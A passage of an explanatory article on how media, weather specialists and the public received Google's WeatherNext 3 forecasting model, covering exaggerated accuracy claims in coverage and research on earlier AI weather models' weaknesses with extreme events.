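Gizmodo and 9to5Google both led their stories with "50% more accurate" rain forecasts. Gizmodo attributed the number to Google and kept the words "up to". Neither site pointed out that Google hadn't said what it was comparing the forecasts with.

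The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Kratiuk wrote in a summary that, thanks to NASA's data, the accuracy of rain and snow forecasts rose by 60%, leaving out "up to" and the fact that NASA's data was also used to measure the improvement.

Engadget wrongly reported that the model improves its rain forecasts by combining NASA's data with Google's own satellite analysis. The model produces a separate forecast for each.

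### What weather specialists have said

Germany's national weather service, the DWD, discussed WeatherNext 3 in its daily article on 6 September. A reader who recommended the article said it describes how AI models will probably coexist with physics-based ones. That view fits WeatherNext 3, which depends on ECMWF's physics-based system.

Specialists have otherwise published little comment on the new model. Lowry's articles on Google's hurricane forecasts are mostly about older models, and Brightband's ranking doesn't include its meteorologists' opinions of the new one. No ECMWF scientist seems to have published an assessment of it.

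The same is true of energy forecasters, although Google promoted the model to their industry. They would probably judge it by a stricter standard than reporters did. A company with wind farms in Texas can already use regional models with finer grids than WeatherNext 3's, so it wouldn't learn much from a comparison with WeatherNext 2. It would want to know whether adding WeatherNext 3's forecasts to the ones it already buys reduces errors at its own turbines. A company in a country without a regional model has more to gain and could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

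Three months is also a short time for forecasters to judge the model. Gear Live argued that it should be considered unproven until forecasters have used it for a full season. For winter storms in Europe and North America, that means waiting until spring 2027.

### Criticism of earlier AI models

Gear Live included comments from two researchers, Erich Fischer and Avantika Gori, and made clear that neither was talking about WeatherNext 3.

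Fischer was commenting on a study of record-breaking weather in 2020, led by Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's physics-based HRES forecast on roughly 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Fischer called the results a warning shot against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

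The results are a good reason for caution about AI forecasts, but they don't apply directly to WeatherNext 3. Developers trained each model in the study to make a single forecast with a low average error, which favours less extreme predictions. Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A single forecast may be the average, 39°C, which would not be a record. An ensemble can have half its members at 42°C, giving a 50% chance of a record.

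A 2026 study found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based system. The study included WeatherNext 2, which suggests that the change of method helps. It covered only heat, so Fischer's warning is still relevant to extreme cold and wind.

A study led by Gori, of Rice University, appeared in March 2026 and covered about 200 tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2025. Its two AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, predicted the storms' tracks well but were less reliable on their strength and structure. Gori said that "windfields can look realistic while still violating key aspects of atmospheric physics".

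Neither of those models is Google's, and in 2025 Google's forecasts of storm strength in the Atlantic were about as good as the official ones, so there is less reason to assume that WeatherNext 3 has the same problem forecasting strength.

But Gori's point about physics still matters, because good average scores don't show that a forecast is physically possible. In a real hurricane, very low pressure at the centre goes with strong winds around it. An AI model could get the pressure about right in one ensemble member and still make the surrounding winds too weak. A meteorologist could look for such cases in WeatherNext 3's full ensemble, which includes both surface wind and sea-level pressure.

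The coverage contains no reply from Google to either researcher. Gizmodo and Gear Live noted that Google tells people to rely on their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

### What the public made of it

In online discussions after the launch, several people complained that Google's weather app had shown no rain while it was pouring. Others replied that every weather app is sometimes wrong. One pointed out that people who open a second app only when Google's is wrong will rarely see the second app's mistakes, so they can't fairly compare the two.

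These complaints are about rain that is already falling, for which Google relies on other models and observations, so they are weak evidence about WeatherNext 3. But they do suggest that a better forecast for the coming days may not impress people whose phones show dry weather while it is raining.

Weather Lab had a mixed reception. Some visitors liked being able to explore the forecasts on a world map straight away. One was confused by the default UTC times and imperial units, and by having to know what an initialization time was. Another wanted the wind direction as a compass bearing, to help people work out where wildfire smoke was heading.
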